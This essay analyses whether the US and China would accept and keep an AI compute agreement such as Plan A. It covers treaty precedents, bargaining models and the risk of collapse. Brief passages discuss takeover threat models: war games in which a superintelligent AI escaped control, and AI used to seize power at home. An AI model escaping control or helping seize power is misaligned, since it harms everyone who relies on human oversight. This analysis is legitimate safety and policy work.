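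The model fits chips imperfectly. Monitoring is partly reversible, because a government can expel inspectors or remove devices, although its rival will still know where the data centres are. A's steps are also much larger than B's. More seriously, delay in the model only postpones the benefits, whereas unmonitored chips become more useful every month as algorithms improve. This is a reason for a large first step that requires little sacrifice from either side, such as seals, cameras and inspectors at every known site, followed by small steps for the devices that reveal more or give the rival control.

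### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, set a percentage timetable for destroying the most dangerous weapons. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. Both had to destroy the same share of their own stock by the same dates, and the treaty's verification annex based the order of destruction on "the principle of levelling out". In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement to bring each side down to 5,000 tonnes, but it never entered into force. That agreement is closer to the rule that equalises unmonitored compute.

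| Share destroyed | Original deadline | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | Before the deadline | April 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | July 2001 | April 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | June 2007 | November 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | July 2023 | September 2017 |

By the time Russia had destroyed the first 1% of its chemical weapons, the United States had destroyed more than a fifth of its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention let a country ask for more time if it explained the delay and supplied a detailed plan, and the members granted extensions to both countries. Delegations from the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, also visited destruction sites in both countries.

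Most of the causes of delay were believable. Russia was short of money after the Soviet collapse. In the United States, local opposition to incineration led to years of disputes and to new plants that used other methods. The treaty made each country pay for destroying its own weapons, but foreign governments helped Russia. The United States spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant at Shchuchye, and Germany, Britain and Canada were among the other donors. Congress held up the money for Shchuchye for about two years, partly because it wanted Russia to disclose its stockpile fully and contribute more itself. Aid gave the donor some influence over the slower side, but using that influence delayed the work further.

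The annex allowed no extension beyond April 2012. By then, the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia about 62%. The members had already decided, over Iran's objections, that both should finish as soon as possible under closer reporting, and they did not treat the delay as a breach of the treaty's basic obligations. Both countries eventually finished, but the final deadline had little force against them as the two largest holders, and they would be much harder to replace in a compute agreement.

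Chemical weapons were also a much easier case. Both governments had largely decided they no longer wanted them, while AI chips earn money and have military uses. A chip waiting for a retrofit can still train a model unless someone has switched it off, whereas a shell in a guarded bunker does nothing. The stockpiles were fixed, so 20% was the same amount every year, but a percentage of a growing chip stock depends on the baseline. American engineers could also help destroy Russian nerve agent without learning much that would strengthen or weaken Russia later, but they might learn a lot in a Chinese data centre.

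### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave slower countries later deadlines from the start. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled substances could delay its obligations by ten years. Developed countries had to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), except for a few essential purposes, by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010.

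Because the treaty fixed the later dates in advance, a country could not gain more time by going slowly. But developing countries could increase their use of CFCs during the delay, and their cuts were based mainly on average use from 1995 to 1997. A compute agreement that gave B a later deadline would need to stop B from adding unmonitored chips before then, or from counting them in its baseline.

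The parties also set up a Multilateral Fund, financed by developed countries, to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. It has provided roughly $4 billion since 1991. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and China ended production for ordinary uses in July 2007, two and a half years early. If a developing country cannot comply because it lacks the promised money or technology, it can notify the other parties. They then meet to decide what to do, and cannot start non-compliance proceedings over that failure before the meeting. A similar clause could stop A from withholding promised kits and then punishing B for being late.

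If India used CFCs for ten more years under the ozone treaty, the damage to the ozone layer affected everyone, and India gained little power over other countries. Ten more years of unmonitored AI chips, by contrast, could decide which country was stronger. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, while a country that gives up a training run has no equally good replacement.

The treaty also sorted countries by development and consumption per person. China received the later deadlines even though it became the largest producer of CFCs. A similar test would poorly predict how fast China can retrofit its chips, and Congress would probably object to giving it extra time on those grounds. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the forecasts estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

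Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, and later measurements traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. A hidden training run releases nothing that a rival could measure from thousands of kilometres away, so a chip agreement can't rely on a similar method to detect slow or dishonest members.

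### MIRI's draft and Plan A

Neither plan sets out in detail what happens when one side is slower. Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues gives every country the same 120 days to consolidate its larger clusters and doesn't provide for extensions. The draft borrows inspection and dispute procedures from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not its system for granting extra time. It mentions the Montreal Protocol only as an example of a treaty that led the United States to change its domestic law. The United States and China would pay for the agreement's technical body, but the draft sets up no fund for countries that can't afford their retrofits.

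The closest the draft comes to a rule on delay is its requirement to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. If only a finished retrofit counted as verification, then after 120 days at the speeds in this example, A would have to switch off 84% of its compute and B 95%. In practice, on-site inspectors could verify the use of many of those chips and so let them keep running. The number of inspectors the slower side admits therefore matters more than how fast its engineers work.

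A dispute over delay would go to the Executive Council. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. The Council can then order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the United States and China each have a veto there, so either could block a finding against itself. The draft also lets a country take protective action alone, even military action as a last resort, if there is credible evidence of illegal work towards superintelligence. A late retrofit alone would not count as such evidence.

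Scher and colleagues also suggest gentler timetables. In one, countries would have ten days to consolidate data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000, so that the deadlines kept pace with inspectors' ability to find the data centres. In another, the two countries would work through six stages, beginning with joint declarations and limited information sharing. These stages have no dates, and the proposal has no rule for what a country should do if it finishes a stage before the other country does.

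Plan A relies on both sides keeping roughly the same pace as they move chips to monitored sites and raise the capability ceiling. *Introducing Plan A* doesn't discuss what happens if one side's sites are ready years before the other's. *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the scenario, describes a worldwide pause on new training runs, which would begin after the countries had declared their compute and last while governments negotiated the rest. The pause would limit what the slower side could do with chips it hadn't yet retrofitted, if inspectors could check the pause on those chips too. The guide also lists slow progress in verification technology as a risk that would make the plan more dangerous, frantic and expensive, but it doesn't treat a gap between the two countries as a separate risk.

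The omission fits the AI Futures Project's broader choice to let governments handle disagreements case by case. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes between governments short of destroying each other's compute. One of the scenario's authors replied that the project had debated how much structure to impose and thought this approach was best, but invited better proposals. For late retrofits, at least, a better procedure seems easy to write. The governments could agree on how much compute a late country must switch off before the retrofits start, when none of them knows which country will be late.

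## Would either side accept the terms, and would they last?

A government will accept a compute agreement only if it expects to do better than it would by racing. If both governments fear a disaster enough, some terms will suit them both. But the leading country will probably hold out for more than the equal footing Plan A offers, unless it thinks racing is very dangerous. How long an agreement lasts depends partly on what each side would have left if the agreement collapsed. Plan A tries to restore the old balance by making new data centres easy to destroy, but critics doubt that either government would go through with it.

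### What is racing worth?

A party's outside option is what it expects to get if there is no agreement. Suppose the full benefit of advanced AI is worth 1, and a race between Country A and Country B ends in disaster with probability 30%, leaving both with nothing. Otherwise A wins everything 70% of the time and B wins everything 30% of the time. Then

A's outside option = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

B's outside option = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

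Now suppose an agreement would cut the risk of disaster to 10%. The two countries would have 0.90 to divide, compared with 0.70 from racing. A will refuse anything below 0.49 and B anything below 0.21, so A's share has to be between 0.49 and 0.69.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way of choosing a point in such a range in "The Bargaining Problem" (1950). He set out four conditions for a reasonable solution. It should waste nothing, treat identical parties identically, not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, and not change when the parties rule out options they wouldn't have chosen anyway. The only rule that meets all four picks the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. Here the product is (a − 0.49) × (0.69 − a), where a is A's share. It is largest when a is 0.59, which leaves B with 0.31, so each gains 0.10.

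An equal split would give each country 0.45. That is more than double what B expects from racing, but A would refuse because it expects 0.49 from racing. A would accept only if it thought the risk of disaster was at least about 36%, since 0.7 × (1 − 0.36) is about 0.45.

Under the very rough assumption that each country's share of the benefits matches its share of compute, both would accept any compute ratio between about 1.2 to 1 and 3.3 to 1. Ratios of 5 to 3 and 5 to 2 both fall inside that range. Unfortunately, the two rules that are easiest to defend in public fall outside it. A would refuse an equal ceiling, and B would refuse an equal percentage cut because it would leave the ratio at 5 to 1.

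The agreement's whole gain comes from lowering the risk of disaster, so a lot depends on what each side believes about that risk. The next table keeps the 0.90 fixed and varies those beliefs.

| What the two sides believe | A's minimum | B's minimum | Gain left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect a 30% risk and a 70% chance that A wins otherwise | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Both expect a 50% risk | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
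| A expects only a 10% risk | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| B thinks the loser would still get 30% of the benefits | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| A thinks it would win 85% of the time, and B thinks it would win 45% | 0.595 | 0.315 | −0.01 |

In the last row, both countries still put the risk of disaster at 30%, but no division is acceptable to both because each is too confident of winning.

### Impatience and long agreements

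Nash's solution leaves out time. In "Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model" (1982), the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled two parties taking turns making offers, with each delay reducing the value of a deal. If they can reply quickly, the party that loses more from delay gets less. Suppose each delay cuts A's gain by twice the percentage it cuts B's. A then gets a third of the 0.20 gain instead of half, so the split becomes about 0.56 to 0.34.

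This assumes that the race continues during the talks, as it is doing now. If the race would instead start only when one country walked out, two equally patient countries would begin from an equal split of 0.45 each, and B would have to give A just enough more to stop it from leaving. A would get 0.49 and B 0.41.

Either government could be the more impatient one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side. If they came to think the American lead in compute would keep growing, they would expect each month of talks to weaken their position. An American president has at most a few years to finish a deal and take credit for it.

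The political scientist James Fearon argued in "Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation" (1998) that expecting an agreement to last can also make it harder to reach. Governments are less tempted to cheat because they have more to lose, but they have more reason to hold out for better terms because they will live with those terms for longer. Suppose better terms are worth 1 unit a year and a government loses 3 units by holding out for them. Holding out would not be worthwhile for a two-year agreement, but it would be for one that lasts from 2029 to 2040, as Plan A would. MIRI's agreement could last for decades, so its parties would have even more reason to hold out.

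Governments could lower the stakes by fixing the terms for a few years at a time, but they would have to bargain again at each review. Plan A relies much more on continuing negotiation. Kokotajlo compares it to US-Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact rather than a single treaty. In one episode of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping settle a dispute about a new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are useful because they narrow what the parties can fight over later. It adds that any decision procedure acceptable to Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa.

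### Would China want an enforced tie?

Scott Alexander argues that an enforced tie should attract the side that is losing. The example fits his argument, since a tie raises B's share from 0.21 to 0.45. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues that the present situation is terrible for China and that Chinese leaders will realise this as AI improves. But to be drawn to a tie, those leaders would have to believe that the race matters and that they are losing it.

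American officials who have negotiated with China disagree about this. The Los Angeles Times interviewed several of them in 2026, before Donald Trump's state visit to China. Four people who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally suspects a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. He also thinks that Chinese leaders care less than Americans do about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that China sees several races and is focusing on spreading AI through its economy. A government with that view expects to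 lose less by coming second in the race to AGI, so it will demand more before it signs.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the 2024 talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI. He said Chinese engineers were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. Some Chinese lab leaders have said they may never catch up.

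Chinese scholars mostly admit that China trails the United States in AI, but they don't treat this as a reason to accept American terms. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published an argument that no major power wants to fall behind, but that AI's risks cross borders and China is open to discussing them. In an article from Fudan University, a scholar named Cai concedes that Chinese models trail the best American ones. Cai argues that more American pressure would backfire, because China would stop chasing closed American models and the contest would become one between worldwide systems of open models. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng argues that China should encourage as many countries as possible to adopt its AI. Both scholars describe ways for China to do well without reaching superintelligence first, which would leave it better off if it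 refused a deal.

Chinese officials have been clearer about unequal arsenals in nuclear diplomacy. In July 2020, Fu Cong, who then ran the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would join the American–Russian nuclear talks "the next day" if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, though he added that he knew this wouldn't happen. He was asking for an equal ceiling, and China might well ask for the same with chips. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain.

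The suspicion Sullivan described could be enough to prevent a deal. If B thinks there is a one-in-three chance that A will trick it and leave it with nothing, B's 0.31 is worth only 0.207, slightly less than racing. A could offer a larger share, or make an early sacrifice that it couldn't easily reverse.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also doubts that China, a rising power ahead in batteries, robots and electricity, will decide within a few years that it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history. One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that the argument for Chinese consent would be much weaker if China caught up, but said that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. This reply is sensible, and it implies that the side in front will usually be harder to persuade.

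### Would the United States give up its lead?

Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because the leader is tempted to think things are going well. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a House committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

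A's decision in the example depends heavily on that belief. If the loser of the race still got 30% of the benefits, racing would be worth only 0.41 to A, so A would accept an equal split. The lead may also be small. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China, United States and AI Race* quotes an estimate by Trump's adviser David Sacks that China is three to six months behind.

American companies have their own reasons to emphasize the race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they have used it to argue against regulation since well before the current boom. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let China get ahead.

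Kokotajlo's best argument for American officials who don't fear losing control of AI is that America may not actually win. The winner could be a company or a president who uses superintelligent AI to take power at home, and China might start a war rather than wait to lose. In the example, A's government would accept an equal split if it thought these dangers made victory worth 8 or 9% less than it first appeared. But the agreement would have to reduce the dangers, or they would make the split worth less as well.

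Kokotajlo also suggests that the United States could slow down by itself without losing much of its lead, because Chinese developers copy so many American ideas. He guesses that limiting research and training to 20% of companies' compute would slow American progress by 25 to 50% and let China catch up only a little. He calls these ideas tentative. If he is right, it would be fairly safe for the United States to slow down first, but China wouldn't need to offer anything in return for restraint it was already getting.

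A frightening incident could change these calculations quickly. Sullivan said that Mythos changed the Trump administration's attitude to talks within weeks. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, and in many of them the American and Chinese players agreed to shut down AI development, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had escaped control.

### Export controls as leverage

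Export controls strengthen A's bargaining position by making B less likely to win a race. If they reduce B's chance from 30% to 20%, the Nash split moves from 0.59 for A and 0.31 for B to 0.66 and 0.24. The gain from an agreement is still 0.20, so a deal remains possible, but A will now accept an equal split only if it thinks the risk of disaster is at least 44%.

A could then offer to relax the controls in exchange for something else. That offer may be worth less to China than it once was, since Beijing has been restricting imports of H200s that Washington would allow. The controls have also increased Chinese distrust. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes them as sweeping, unilateral measures that began in October 2022 and were meant to slow China down while American companies pursued AGI.

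Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, mainly because of smuggling. The Chinese government may be unable to find all the chips smuggled into the country. Even if both governments wanted a deal, China couldn't prove that it had declared all its chips, and the United States would suspect a secret project. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

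Some Americans worry about giving too much away. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern of Beijing winning easier terms by saying it is behind, as Washington now thinks happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. Pleading weakness would be a mistake under Nash's solution, which gives a weaker party less. It makes sense only when negotiators divide burdens by need, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. American negotiators may therefore prefer a formula that doesn't depend on which side is behind.

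### The dry-tinder objection

The most serious objection to Plan A's terms is about what happens if they fail. Forethought, a research organisation, compares the compute that countries would build under the plan to dry tinder stacked inside a city with a fire outside. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, attributes the objection to the researcher Tom Davidson.

Plan A would hold back improvements in algorithms from about 2030 but let compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than without the deal, and progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster,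 and the same progress would take less than a day. A country that broke the agreement could also immediately start using the algorithms that governments had let companies publish but not run. By then, many more companies and countries would have enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion.

The figure of less than a day is probably too extreme. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Forethought's piece was posted, pointed out that some experiments take a week to give results however many chips are available. If extra compute can't shorten a quarter of the original year, the explosion takes at least three months. Three months is still only a quarter of the time governments would otherwise have had to react.

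*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, accepts that extra compute could make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous than never having slowed down. It still defends building the compute, arguing that some AI progress during the slowdown can help with safety research and that governments can guard chips more easily than algorithms. Spare compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as having models reason in text people can read.

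The essay cites another co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously deteriorating in its first ten years. The 0.90 in the example assumed that the agreement would hold. If there is an even chance that it collapses before either side has gained anything, the agreement is worth half of 0.90 plus half the value of the later race. If the later race is no more dangerous than today's, the total is 0.80, which is still higher than the 0.70 from racing now. If the later race has a 50% risk of disaster, the total is exactly 0.70, and the countries have no reason to sign. The case for signing therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the later race would be, although this calculation understates Plan A's value because both sides would benefit from the years before a collapse.

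Forethought suggests the opposite approach of banning new data centres and chip factories at first while letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add compute later if this proved unsafe, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres. The drawback is that secret projects could copy the better algorithms. Forethought leans towards this plan but isn't sure that it is safer, and still sympathises with Plan A overall. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a similar plan and thinks that tight limits on compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

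### Data centres built to be destroyed

Plan A addresses the danger of a breakdown through "mutually assured compute destruction", using the kill switches and foreign data centres that Kokotajlo suggested. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains why American data centres would go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The owner couldn't defend a site so close to its rival, but it could destroy the chips before they were captured. If the data centres were further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them or decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

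Both countries would also keep a smaller reserve of chips in "cold storage" that would survive if the deal broke down. Shares of the reserve would reflect the balance before the deal. By Forethought's figures for 2040, the United States would have 35% of the world's working compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%, while the reserves would be split 80%, 8% and 12% respectively.

The reserve should make the United States more likely to sign. Suppose the agreement has a 50% chance of collapsing into a race no more dangerous than today's. If A's chance of winning that later race has fallen from 70% to 55%, an agreement with the Nash split is worth 0.4875 to A, slightly less than the 0.49 from racing now. If the reserve restores that chance to 70%, the agreement is worth 0.54 to A. Forethought doubts that the reserve would fully restore the balance, because China would keep what it had learned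 about algorithms and probably chipmaking, and China also has more industry.

But the reserve makes China less willing to punish an American violation. If China destroyed the American data centres and lost its own in return, its compute would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence would here stop the victim of a violation from acting, and Plan A depends on the victim being willing to act. Each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, which would wipe out much of both economies.

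Kokotajlo accepts that destruction would be costly and says this is deliberate, so that governments use it only as a last resort. He also expects the agreement to become more stable over time, because each year both countries would have more to lose if it collapsed. The growing potential loss would give them a good reason not to break the agreement, but it would also make a threat to destroy everything over one violation less believable.

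Speed is another problem, because a delay of a few days could be too long if an intelligence explosion took two weeks. The violator could also copy its models out before losing its chips. Kokotajlo proposes publishing research logs as the work happens, so that rival companies and governments would notice a dangerous run almost at once. This would help against a company that was careless or hoped nobody was looking, but much less against a government that had tampered with the equipment producing the logs.

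Friedman argues that data centres that are easy to destroy could invite a surprise attack, sabotage or a rushed decision during a false alarm. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might also destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage. Forethought raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres after a violation without asking a human. This would avoid human hesitation but remove the chance to discover that the alarm was false.

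### Does a cheater gain by slowing the leader?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a secret Chinese project has less than a 10% chance of winning, and the group concludes that China would have no reason to try. A reader of its blog objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing and cheating even if the secret project failed.

B does gain in the example, getting 0.31 instead of 0.21, but it would get that without cheating. Whether cheating is also worthwhile depends on how the chance of winning compares with the chance of getting caught. Suppose a secret project has a 10% chance of giving B the whole 0.90, and discovery would return both countries to today's race. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the chance of discovery is above 59%. A success rate below 10% therefore isn't enough to rule out cheating, and Plan A also depends on good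 detection. A more dangerous later race would deter cheating better, because B would lose more if inspectors found the project. If that race had a 50% risk of disaster, a 37% chance of discovery would be enough to deter B.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* is less confident than the scenario. It gives a chance of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the agreement or forces the others to abandon it. That estimate includes outcomes other than a Chinese victory.

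Kokotajlo's broader reply is that anyone who fears small secret projects should fear open racing even more. If a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in months with their far larger stocks of compute. Discovering that little compute is enough would therefore make both the agreement and the race less attractive. It would weaken the case for an agreement only if it reduced the agreement's value more than the race's.

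### Third countries

A balance between two countries is stable only while nobody else has enough compute to upset it. Before the deal, by Forethought's figures, the United States has four times as much compute as China and the rest of the world combined. By 2040, the rest of the world would have the most of the three, though any two together would have more than the third.

Low ceilings would have a similar effect much sooner. Suppose Country C has 1.5 million units and stays outside an agreement that limits A to 3.33 million and B to 2 million. When A had 10 million units, C hardly mattered. Now B and C together have more than A, so both A and B will want C's support, and C can ask for something in return.

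Countries that make essential equipment could also demand a share of the gain, even if they own few chips. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan manufactures most leading AI chips, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory. If the agreement needed the consent of a third country, C, which had no chance of winning the race itself, the Nash solution would divide the gain of 0.20 equally among the three countries. A would get 0.56, B 0.28 and C 0.07. Each additional country with a veto would reduce what the others get.

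Kokotajlo expects most countries to want an agreement, because otherwise the United States or China would build superintelligence without them. He imagines most major countries forming a consortium within a year or two, but admits that his team was vague about the negotiations and about how much power each member would have. Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they have their own interests. Kokotajlo responds that the United States and China could choose other countries to host the data centres. A country like Mongolia has almost no AI industry, and might welcome part-ownership of the data centres and the right to see what happens inside them.

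Mutual threats to destroy data centres are also harder to arrange among three powers. Forethought considers where Europe's data centres would go if Europe had caught up. If some were within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither could stop a European project alone. The United States would have to trust China to do its part, and China and Europe could start an intelligence explosion together that the United States couldn't stop. If nobody could destroy the European sites, the United States and China would each hesitate to destroy the other's, since Europe would then be far ahead of both.

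A country that can't compete in AI might prefer to disrupt everyone else. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage rivals' AI projects, because China can still hope to win. Plan A's data centres would give such a country easy targets, and an attack on those in Mongolia that looked like China's work could lead the United States to destroy China's data centres in Canada. The two governments would therefore need a way to determine who was responsible before either retaliated, even though fear of a very fast intelligence explosion would push them to act within days.
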